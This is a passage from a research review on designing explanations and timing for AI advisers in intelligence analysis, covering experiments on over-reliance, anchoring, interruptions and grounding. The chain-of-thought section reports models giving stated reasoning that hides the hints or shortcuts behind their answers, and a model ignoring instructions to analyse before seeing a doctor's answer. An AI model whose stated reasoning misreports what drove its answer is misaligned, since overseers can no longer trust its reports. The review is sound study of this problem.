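Many researchers expected explanations to help people recognise when a machine was wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so each had a chance to correct the other. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews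 and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus only above 90% accuracy, so copying the AI would not earn it.

One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Other groups also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave short arguments for answers to the logic questions. Each group had about 100 people.

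People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, people who saw its answer and confidence 89%, and people who also saw an explanation of its answer 88%. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, so people were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by people did no better.

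The book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong about one, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. The researchers also showed the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

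Earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues point out that in those studies the AI alone did better than the team. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with help, while the AI scored 87%. When a machine is that much better than its user, anything that makes the user agree with it more will raise the score. Some invented figures for yes-or-no questions show the effect:

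| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the machine's right answers | 95% | 97% |
| Rejects its wrong answers | 50% | 40% |
| Team accuracy if the machine is right 84% of the time | 88% | 88% |
| Team accuracy if the machine is right 95% of the time | 93% | 94% |

With the stronger machine, explanations raise the team's accuracy even though people catch fewer errors. An agency that measured only average accuracy would conclude that the explanations were working, which is a serious mistake if the analyst is there mainly to catch the machine's rare errors. The experiment used online workers, short tasks and an AI system that predates today's language models, so its percentages may not apply to analysts. Scoring responses to right and wrong advice separately, as the experiment did, is still the best way to measure what an explanation does.

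### Whether expertise changes the benefit

A machine teammate keeps acting while the person works, whereas advice on a review is a single answer. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied people working with an unfamiliar robot in the computer game Minecraft. The robot gave no explanation, showed a short phrase about its current decision, or showed a decision tree, a diagram of the rules it used to choose its actions.

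In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions when it paused. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the decision tree helped them predict its behaviour, which made the tree the better explanation by the workshop's standard.

In the second experiment, 30 people built a house with the robot as quickly as they could. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation or the tree. The 17 faster players took longer when they had explanations. They were also slower when the robot displayed what it thought they were doing as well as its own rules. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the faster players already knew well enough how a cooperative robot would behave, so reading about it took more time than it saved. Participants overall still rated the robot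 with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one that explained nothing.

The groups were small, and the researchers divided participants into experts and novices after noticing two clusters in how fast people built the house alone. The result is therefore a reason to test explanations separately on experts and novices, but it does not yet justify a rule for designing them. The experts also knew the game well, but not the robot. An analyst who knows shipping well may not need a machine to explain a customs form, but she still needs to know that the machine tends to link unrelated firms. She can also usually stop to read an explanation, while a player who did so lost time.

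### Whether a language model's stated reasoning is accurate

Language models can write out the steps that lead to an answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. The text looks like a description of the process, but it may leave out what actually determined the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four tests for such reasoning, which apply to the shipments as follows:

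- *Causal relevance:* each step matters, so changing the telephone number on one form should change the answer.
- *Causal dependence:* the conclusion really depends on the stated reasons and was not settled beforehand.
- *Completeness:* the reasoning mentions everything important that influenced the answer, including the analyst's stated suspicion.
- *Soundness:* each step follows properly from the ones before it.

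Barez and colleagues review experiments in which models failed these tests. In one, researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often picked that position on later questions and gave detailed reasons for wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In a 2025 experiment, researchers added a hint to the question that suggested an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

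Other failures are less harmful. A model may miscalculate one side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the change. The answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would not reach it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly from a memorised pattern for numbers of about that size, but when asked, it described the method of carrying digits taught in schools. Barez and colleagues regard reasoning that leaves out such a shortcut as incomplete but still useful if somebody validates it, and reasoning that hides the influence of a hint as actively misleading.

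These models are well behind the current ones, so the percentages may no longer hold. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests with hints can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithful reasoning is dangerous. The analyst's difficulty is that a model's silence tells her little. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her stated suspicion influenced the answer, and that the model would mention such an influence 25% of the time. If it mentions nothing, the chance that she influenced it falls only to 43%:

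(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

The analyst can learn more by running the search again without mentioning her suspicion. If the model no longer claims the link, her remark probably caused the original claim, although she should run both versions of the search several times because a model's answers can vary. She can't find a memorised shortcut this way, because that requires access to the model's internal activity, which an agency may not have if it rents the model from a company.

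### Whether readers catch errors in stated reasoning

Readers also have to notice when the reasoning is faulty. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online workers to read a model's moral judgement of a scenario with a picture. Each person saw one case and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted errors in some of the cases.

| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error |
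|---|---|
| No planted error | 16% |
| A missing step | 39% |
| A contradiction | 69% |
| An invented detail | 66% |

Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to them. They were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in model reasoning without planted errors. In the shipment case, a missing step might be the customs records of 30 other firms that use the same telephone number. Some participants may reasonably have thought a missing step too obvious to state, which may partly explain the 39%.

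Readers also reported errors more often when the reasoning used tentative words such as "might" and "perhaps" (50% of cases) than when it used confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely" (41%). Their stated trust hardly changed. People who missed a planted error trusted the model about as much as those who had read reasoning without an error. A designer who relied on trust ratings would therefore miss that confident wording made people less alert.

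A second model could check the reasoning, but it has similar difficulty with missing steps. In Park and colleagues' tests, a model given a general instruction to look for errors found 31% of them. When the instruction described the types of error, it found 79% with no more false alarms. When the instruction was aimed at missing steps, it found 90% but also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

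The experiment shows which flaws readers notice when asked to look. It had no group that saw only the judgement, so it cannot show whether reading the reasoning makes people better or worse at rejecting a wrong answer. Moral judgements also differ from intelligence questions, where an analyst can often open the underlying documents.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested the wrong kind. On this view, an explanation helps when it lets a person check an answer with much less effort than working it out again. Highlighting words in a short review saves almost no effort, since Bansal and colleagues' participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge one. A reader given a persuasive argument for an answer to a logic question still has to solve the problem. But showing the analyst the two boxes on the customs forms that contain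 the same number could save her hours of searching. She could also verify the match without knowing how the system found it, so this use of explanations does not require them to describe the system's reasoning faithfully.

Suppose 10% of the system's claims of this kind are wrong, and acting on a false link wastes 20 hours. Accepting a claim unchecked therefore wastes two hours on average. If checking from scratch takes four hours, the analyst does better to accept the claim or ignore it. If the explanation cuts the check to 20 minutes, checking is worthwhile even if it catches only 60% of errors, because it still prevents an average of 1.2 hours of wasted work. An analyst who accepts claims without checking them might seem to trust the system blindly when she is really responding to how long checking takes.

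This argument is strong, but it needs a direct test. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that helps people find errors in a model's reasoning. Its designers first surveyed nine experienced users, eight of whom said they sometimes or often reviewed such reasoning. This shows some demand for help with checking, but not that easier checking makes people more accurate. To test that, an experiment would have to vary how hard the answers are to check, keep the answers themselves the same, and count how many wrong ones people accept.

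A quick check also misses some false claims. In the example, 10 of 100 claims are wrong and the check finds 6, so 4 of the 94 that pass are still false. The explanations for those four probably cite only real documents and matching telephone numbers, but leave out a record that would change the conclusion. To catch them, the analyst needs the system to list every other firm that uses the number, including those that weaken its claim.

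## When a machine should explain itself

A complete and accurate explanation can still come at the wrong time. If an analyst reads the machine's explanation for linking two trading companies before she has opened the customs forms, she may never form her own view. If she reads it after a minister has ordered the cargo seized, it is too late to inform that decision.

Timing covers whether an explanation comes before, during or after the analyst's own judgement, and whether she has to ask for it. A designer must also decide whether an unrequested message should interrupt her at once or wait until her next pause. Laird and colleagues wanted machines that would reason about when to explain. Experimenters have usually fixed the timing and tested the machine's answer, sometimes with its reasons, so much of the evidence concerns advice in general.

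### Anchoring on the machine's answer

Anchoring is the tendency of a final judgement to stay close to the first answer a person considered. Suppose the analyst, working from the customs forms alone, would put the chance of a common buyer at 40%. If she sees the machine's figure of 70% before she reads the forms, she might settle on 60%. She is unlikely to notice the machine's influence, because she never formed her own estimate of 40% to compare. Her own first answer can also anchor her. Once she has written down 40%, she may stay there even when the machine produces good evidence for 70%.

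People can be right to give a machine's advice substantial weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts moved, on average, about halfway from their own estimates to the AI's (a weight of advice of 0.51), and further under time stress. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is as accurate as the expert and makes different errors, because averaging cancels some of both. Anchoring is harmful when wrong advice moves people as much as right advice does.

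In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the timing of AI advice on 19 veterinary radiologists, each of whom checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, which they could revise after seeing the AI's assessment.

| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
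|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold differ little in the AI's confidence, so comparing them let the researchers isolate the effect of the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. In the other group the figures were 40% and 25%, a much smaller difference.

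Radiologists who diagnosed first avoided some bad advice, but largely by ignoring good advice too. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's flags, although the AI alone was right 94% of the time. They also found the AI less useful. Recording a diagnosis first did not make them measurably slower. The order hardly mattered for findings that threatened the animal's life, which they may have examined more carefully. The study had too few participants to detect small differences in accuracy.

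### Making people commit first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before accepting a machine's answer. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which required them to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

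| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs prevented some of the harm from bad suggestions, but people using them still did much worse on the questions with bad suggestions than people with no AI. Average accuracy across all questions hardly changed. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second delay. That matters for an intelligence agency because a delay is much easier to add to existing software.

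People over-relied on the AI less when they used the designs they found harder, liked less and trusted less. An agency that let analysts vote on the interface might therefore end up with the one that does least to prevent over-reliance. The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy demanding thought. Among those who enjoy it, forcing raised the rate of choosing both the right ingredient and the right replacement from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the others, the rise was small enough to be chance.

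When people make their own judgement before seeing a machine's recommendation, the effect on how much they rely on the machine is clearer than the effect on how well they choose when to rely on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which some people predicted a risk before seeing an AI's recommendation. Predicting first could improve their reliance on the AI, but it did not necessarily help them tell when the AI's judgement was better than their own.

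Future army officers are similarly reluctant to revise their judgments. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets could change their answers after receiving advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst. They did so less often than members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test. Describing the adviser as extensively tested nearly doubled how often the cadets changed their answers, but made almost no difference to the public.

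Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. But the cadets got 77% of the practice questions right and the public 52%, barely better than guessing, so the cadets had more reason to keep their first answers. The researchers also made the advice right or wrong at random, whether or not they called the adviser well tested, so that description was no guide to the advice's accuracy. Everyone answered before getting the advice, so the experiment cannot show what effect that order had.

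### Order of advice with language models

A language model can discuss a case as well as label it, which might make it less important whether the person or the machine answers first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The difference between 85% and 82% is small enough to be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, doctors who started with the AI scored about 9 percentage points higher.

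The AI alone averaged 87%, so anything that made people follow it more would tend to raise their scores, as in the earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues discussed. Even so, scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after doctors in the answer-first group consulted the AI.

This trial also found anchoring in the model. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering them, but it evidently did not. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list 48% of the time when it had seen them, against 3% when it had not. Instructing a model to work independently is therefore not enough to stop it from repeating an analyst's suspicion back to her as its own finding. The software should give the model the question without her answer,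 store the result, and reveal it once she has committed to an answer.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes the experiment closest to analysts' work. In it, 393 people acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in exchange for an end to lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and a union resolution. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision, and could use GPT-4o for all of that time, part of it or none. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how far to trust them, and lost points for invented material, errors and repetition.

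| When GPT-4o was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it at the end, many of whom had too little time left to use it well. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal is statistically significant, although the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes could be due to chance.

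Extra time helped people who began alone because they used it to think of more arguments. Their 30-minute essays contained about two more arguments that were in none of the model's responses than their 10-minute essays did. For people who had the model from the start, the gain was 0.3 or less. With 30 minutes, people who had the model throughout could recall the main points of 2.0 of the seven documents, compared with 3.0 for people who never had it. Weaker recall would make it harder for an analyst to defend her report to colleagues, even if the text were just as good.

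People who had 30 minutes and got the model only at the end wrote about as many arguments as people working alone, but balanced the two sides better. Some had argued only against the company's offer until the model listed points in favour of it. An analyst with a week could therefore draft her view and then ask the machine for the opposing case. An analyst with an hour would do better to start with the machine's summary. However, the scores measure people's arguments, not whether they reached the right decision.

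People can also find a model convincing without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or without any advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Donations depend largely on values, so advice about the facts of a shipment might influence people more.

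In another approach, the machine never gives a recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who answer first are less likely to use an AI's advice even when it is more accurate, and that people who see the AI first decide faster and feel more confident. It explores "evaluative AI", which supplies evidence for and against the possible answers while the person decides. In the shipment case, the system would list the evidence for a common buyer and for a shared freight agent, along with the evidence against each. The analyst would have no verdict to anchor on, but the selection and order of the evidence could still influence her.

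### Offering an explanation or waiting for a question

An analyst who asks for an explanation is ready to read it, but unsolicited advice can interrupt her. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people may also resist such advice when it contradicts their first idea. In their own study, a design that showed the suggestion only when people pressed a button did no worse than the other forcing designs.

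A machine that explains itself only when asked can miss confident analysts, because people ask when they feel unsure. An analyst confident that two companies share a buyer has no reason to ask whether they might share a freight agent. After the required exchange in the medical trial, 14 of the 43 doctors who had answered first asked the AI nothing more, compared with 3 of the 27 who had started with the AI. All 14 still changed at least one answer after reading its opinion, so some of the benefit came from text they did not have to request.

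A machine that learns to offer help only when people welcome it could also drift towards agreeing with them. *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (2023) observed 13 professional data analysts, none of them working for intelligence agencies. Eight often liked suggestions that matched their own ideas or plans. But many said that suggestions had helped them consider new approaches, which a system that waited for questions might never have offered.

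A compromise would be a small marker showing that the machine has finished its assessment. The analyst would open the marker after recording her own assessment. It should appear whether or not the machine agrees with her, because a marker that appeared only on disagreement would reveal the machine's answer to any yes-or-no question.

### What an interruption costs

The National Academies committee reviewed research on interruptions at work and found that they do the most harm when the task is complex, when they do not come at a natural break, and when they require a switch to a different piece of work. People sometimes compensate by working harder afterwards, which causes them stress and frustration, but in other cases the work gets worse.

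An analyst comparing two companies may be keeping in mind a March shipment, a change of company name and a doubt about one signature. If a message arrives then, she may have to go back several steps to rebuild the comparison. The same message would disrupt her much less once she had finished with one company's records and written a note. A message about another country's army would disrupt her more than one about these companies, because she would have to recall a different set of facts and questions.

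Even useful information interrupts an analyst's work, because she has to switch her attention to it. A second machine may interrupt while she is dealing with the first one's message, which makes it even harder to recover her place. People who recover well often note where they were before they turn away. Software could help by saving the open documents and her last few actions, although this would not record what she was thinking.

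The committee suggested that machines send evidence of unusually serious risks at once and schedule the rest. The direction of these findings is clearer than their size. Much of the laboratory work used rapid tasks such as sorting shapes by colour, and other studies were of office workers or people managing several tasks on a flight deck. The committee wanted more research on how a task's difficulty and priority, which both matter greatly to an analyst, affect the way people switch between tasks.

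### A rule for explaining now or later

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. In it, *p* is the chance that the analyst is about to make an error, *q* is the chance that an explanation would prevent it, and *L* is the harm the error would cause. Waiting until her next pause makes the interruption less disruptive but brings a risk, *r*, that the explanation will come too late.

Value of explaining now = p × q × L − cost of interrupting now

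Value of waiting = (1 − r) × p × q × L − cost of interrupting at the pause

The machine should explain now if doing so has positive value and is worth more than waiting. If both values are negative, it should say nothing. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance of an error, and an explanation would prevent half of such errors. An interruption takes 5 minutes now or 1 minute at the next pause, but there is a 20% chance that the pause will come too late. The table shows the net value of each choice in minutes.

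| Cost of the error | Explain now | Wait for the pause | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | −4 | −0.2 | Say nothing |
| 60 minutes | −2 | 1.4 | Wait |
| 600 minutes | 25 | 23 | Explain now |

For the 60-minute error, an immediate explanation saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average but loses 5. Waiting saves 80% of those 3 minutes, or 2.4, and loses 1. For the 600-minute error, the average saving is 30 minutes, and waiting gives up 20% of that, or 6 minutes, to gain 4. With these figures, the machine should not explain errors that would waste less than 25 minutes, should wait to explain those that would waste between 25 and 400, and should explain larger ones immediately.

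Small mistakes in the estimates can change whether the machine should explain now or wait. If the true chance of an error in the last case is 5%, explaining now is worth 10 minutes and waiting is worth 11. A machine also has most difficulty estimating *p* when it is confidently wrong. Khaitan and colleagues' test on open geometry problems showed that a model's estimates of its own success can be very inaccurate.

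The calculation omits two harms of interrupting. An analyst who receives frequent messages learns to ignore later ones, and an explanation that includes the machine's conclusion can anchor her before she has reached her own. A designer could count both against interrupting now. That would raise the threshold for doing so while she is still forming a view and lower it once she has recorded a judgement.

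### Events that could trigger an explanation

A machine can't calculate every quantity in the rule from moment to moment, so it needs simpler signals. Each of the following signals would catch some errors and miss others.

| Trigger | Example in the shipment case | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A company that trades in textiles imports machine tools | Unusual events are often innocent, and a skilled smuggler makes shipments look ordinary |
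| Low confidence | The system gives a link only a 55% chance | It stays silent about confident mistakes |
| Disagreement | The analyst rejects a link that the system accepts | Both may be wrong, or the system may have copied her view |
| Changed plan | The system stops searching by telephone number and uses addresses | Most changes are trivial, and a search can drift off course without any single large change |
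| Irreversible step | The system is about to send a query to a foreign partner | It may not realise that the query reveals what the agency is investigating |

The triggers relate to different parts of the rule. Surprise, low confidence and disagreement suggest that an error is more likely. An irreversible step makes an error more harmful, and an explanation at the next pause will come too late. Before such a step, an explanation alone is not enough, and the system should stop until the analyst approves.

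If a system used all five triggers at once, and each fired needlessly on 5% of the system's steps, independently of the others, at least one would fire needlessly on about 23% of steps. Requiring two triggers to fire together would reduce the number of needless messages but would miss any error that sets off only one. An agency could start with the trigger for irreversible steps, which people can list in advance, and use past cases to decide which other triggers prevent enough errors to justify the interruptions.

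Telling an analyst that the machine disagrees will help only if she reconsiders, and the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study rarely did. Pointing to the form that conflicts with her view would give her something to check.

### Adapting to workload and trust

A more ambitious idea is to measure the person's state and adjust explanations to it. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose such a system for emergency teams, whose members have to trust a machine without time to get to know it. Sensors would record brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements, from which software would estimate workload, stress and emotion. Rules would combine these estimates with a score for the machine's performance to rate the person's trust as low, medium or high. The system would then adjust the timing, length, detail and format (speech, text or pictures)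 of its explanations.

The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a measurement can belong partly to two categories. For example, a stress level of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as half medium and half high. Under one rule, high workload, high stress and negative emotion together indicate low trust. In an example set in a disaster zone, an overloaded drone operator would hear a brief message that the path is clear and certainty is high, then get detailed pictures when calmer.

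Fernando and colleagues have not tested this proposal, and they call for trials in simulated emergencies. One difficulty is that the signals have many causes. An analyst's heart may race because she has just realised that a coup has begun, while her trust in the machine is unchanged. The National Academies committee noted that pupil size and heart rate can reflect workload, which is different from trust.

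The system's goal of increasing trust and reducing workload over time is a greater concern. When the AI performs badly, the system can offer a reassuring explanation to win back trust, even though the analyst ought to trust the AI less. Fernando and colleagues also want trust to match the machine's ability, and they call for safeguards against misplaced trust, but a system that tries to reverse every fall in trust would work against that aim.

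The system would avoid this conflict if it used the signals only to time its messages. It could hold a routine message while the analyst seemed busy and deliver it unchanged later. It might not need body sensors, since saving a draft or closing a file marks a likely pause.

### Agents that work for hours

An agent that searches and drafts for hours needs a policy on when to report, because the analyst may be working on something else and not see it go wrong. Laird and colleagues say that a teammate should tell the others if it cannot complete its task, or if it finishes early and is free to help. They add that a machine creates extra work if a person must keep checking on it. Experiments in which people receive one piece of advice on a short task provide little evidence about how often such an agent should report.

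A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the agent takes a wrong turn once in every 600 minutes of work on average, and each report costs the analyst 5 minutes and reveals any wrong turn. With a report every *T* minutes, a wrong turn wastes about half of *T* before she catches it, so the average loss per minute of the agent's work is roughly:

T / (2 × 600) + 5 / T

The loss is smallest when T = √(2 × 5 × 600), which is about 77 minutes. It is then 8 minutes for each hour the agent works. With reports every 15 minutes, the loss would be 21 minutes an hour, nearly all of it reading time, and with a single report after four hours it would be 13. In these figures, a minute of the agent's work is worth as much as a minute of the analyst's. If it is worth only a tenth as much, the best interval is about four hours, unless a deadline makes the lost time matter more.

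An interim report should probably leave out the agent's provisional conclusion if the analyst has not yet recorded her own. She can still redirect the agent using a list of the sources it has opened, the changes to its plan and the questions it cannot answer. This would preserve some of the benefit that Zhi and colleagues found when people with enough time began alone.

Early conclusions may also be less reliable, because the order in which agents find evidence can affect their answers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on search results containing the same documents, varying only whether a document supporting the right answer or one supporting a wrong answer came first. The order affected the answers of nine models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the researchers detected an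 effect in only one.

When the misleading document was listed first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the document supporting the right answer, and in 43% of the trials in which it did not. The model chose what to open, so the difference may partly reflect which questions were easy for it. Even so, if a report listed the search results an agent had not opened, the analyst would know where to look for a mistake.

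The calculation changes again when one person supervises many agents, as the CIA's deputy director expects officers to do. If ten agents each reported every 77 minutes, the analyst would get a message about every 8 minutes, and reading them would take 50 of every 77 minutes. The agents would have to pool their routine reports and deliver them at her breaks, but any agent about to take an irreversible step would have to stop and ask her first. A program would then have to rank the items in the pooled report, and the analyst could also anchor on the ones at the top.

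## Joint attention and perspective-taking

Even a well-timed message is useless if it concerns a different report from the one the analyst has in mind. Suppose two reports arrive about the same foreign port. Report A describes new cranes on the docks, and report B describes crates of spy satellite parts that left the port under guard. The analyst asks the machine to compare "the port report" with last month's shipping data. It uses report A, but she meant report B. To avoid such mistakes, the machine needs evidence of what she is attending to, and she needs to see which report it chose. The machine may also have to account for what she hasn't read or has no clearance to read.

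### Attending to the same thing together

Psychologists disagree about how much joint attention requires. *Who Leads and Who Follows* (2025), a paper on child development, describes two definitions in use. The looser one requires only that a person look where someone else is looking, while the stricter one also requires both people to "know together that they are attending to the same thing".

Teamwork depends on the stricter kind of joint attention. Two analysts at separate desks may both have report B open by coincidence, but neither can say "that last paragraph" and expect the other to understand. If each secretly glimpsed the other's screen, both would know that the other was reading B, but neither could assume that the other had also looked, so they still could not rely on the phrase. Once one of them catches the other's eye and nods at the screen, both can refer to the report freely.

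Siposova and Carpenter, in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, argue that "joint attention" covers several processes, which they arrange in levels from monitoring another person's attention to common, mutual and shared attention. Software that logs which documents an analyst opens only monitors her attention. She can't rely on the log to settle which document "the port report" means unless the screen shows her what the machine has inferred, for example with the line "Working from report B, paragraph 4". The log can also be wrong about her attention, since a report may stay open while she is on the phone.

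A machine can take part in joint attention without any experience of attending. For the work, each partner needs to be able to act on the other's focus and to get some sign that the other has registered its own. People seem willing to treat a machine's signals as useful. In *The Role of Intentional Stance Beliefs and Agent Appearance on Gaze Use*, an experiment in virtual reality, people kept using an artificial character's gaze to coordinate with it, although they could also use hand gestures.

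### How partners build common ground

Joint attention is one way to add to common ground. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the general process "grounding" and divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker says something. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. Until then, the listener may not have noticed the words, may have misheard them, or may have heard them correctly but missed what they meant. The machine that chose report A processed every word of the request correctly but missed what the request meant.

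People in conversation work to understand each other only until both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. An analyst who wants some background on the port may not care which report the machine opens first, but if the result will go into a warning to the president, she should confirm the report, the paragraph and the dates.

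Clark and Brennan list three common kinds of evidence that a listener has understood: an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn, and continued attention. They also explain that if every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, the conversation could never progress. An appropriate answer avoids this problem because it shows understanding and moves the conversation on at the same time.

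An appropriate answer is weaker evidence that both parties mean the same report when it comes from a language model. A colleague who replied in detail about guarded crates would almost certainly have report B in mind. A model asked whether "the port report" suggests military activity can write a fluent, relevant answer from report A, and the wording may not reveal the mistake.

People also try to minimise the combined work of both partners. The analyst says "the port report" instead of reading out a serial number because a colleague who was unsure would ask. This saves effort only if the partner does ask. According to *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a 2024 comparison found that language models were 77.5% less likely than people to produce grounding acts, and often presumed common ground instead. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) counts these acts by both the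 person and the model, and separates those that advance the conversation from those that address a possible failure or resolve an ambiguity. An agency could use the same method on its own chat logs. If analysts were doing nearly all the repairs, the machine would be saving them less time than its quick answers suggested.

### What replaces gaze and pointing

Two analysts at one desk can see and hear each other, share their surroundings and speak without delay. Clark and Brennan treat these as features of a medium, along with whether people can send and receive at the same time, whether turns stay in order, and whether messages can be revised before sending and reread later. Typed chat removes sight and sound but leaves a record. Messages from an agent that works for hours are more like e-mail, where other matters may come up between a question and its answer, so the reader has to work out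 what the answer refers to.

Most of the techniques people use to fix a reference face to face have a counterpart in work with documents and maps.

| Face to face | Possible counterpart in documents, maps and chat |
|---|---|
| Offer another description of the person or object | "Do you mean the report on the guarded crates?" |
| Point, look or touch | Highlight the paragraph, or draw a box on the map |
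| Confirm one part before going on | Confirm the report before starting the comparison |
| Use a questioning tone for a doubtful name | Mark the reading of a smudged ship's name as uncertain |
| Repeat exact words or digits | Repeat the coordinates in full |

Repeating details can be worth the effort even for routine matters. Clark and Brennan describe calls to British directory enquiries in which customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. A machine could likewise repeat back a container number before spending two hours tracing it.

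Experiments with pairs of people support the use of shared displays. *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) reports that seeing a common workspace helps pairs communicate and perform better on physical tasks. In *Gazed and Confused*, D'Angelo and Gergle showed people working remotely a graphic of their partner's gaze, and found that pairs referred more accurately to objects that were hard to put into words. A grey smudge on a satellite image is hard to describe, while a report can be identified by its serial number, so gaze markers are likely to help imagery analysts more than people who work mainly with text.

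An analyst and a machine can each misread the other's highlights. Wenskovitch and colleagues divide communication with a machine into what the person expresses, how the machine interprets it, how the machine responds, and how the person interprets the response. An analyst may highlight a sentence because it is important or because she doubts it, and a machine that confuses the two will search for the wrong thing. She may also assume that a passage the machine highlights is the whole basis for its answer, when it was only one of twenty sources.

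CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, adds that people who communicate through a machine also need common ground with each other. Two analysts who each receive a summary of "the port report" may discuss it at length before finding that their summaries cover different reports.

### When a clarifying question reduces checking

Asking "The cranes or the crates?" would have prevented the machine's mistake, but answering such a question may make people less careful with what follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, each with three fixed requirements. An AI assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

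| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
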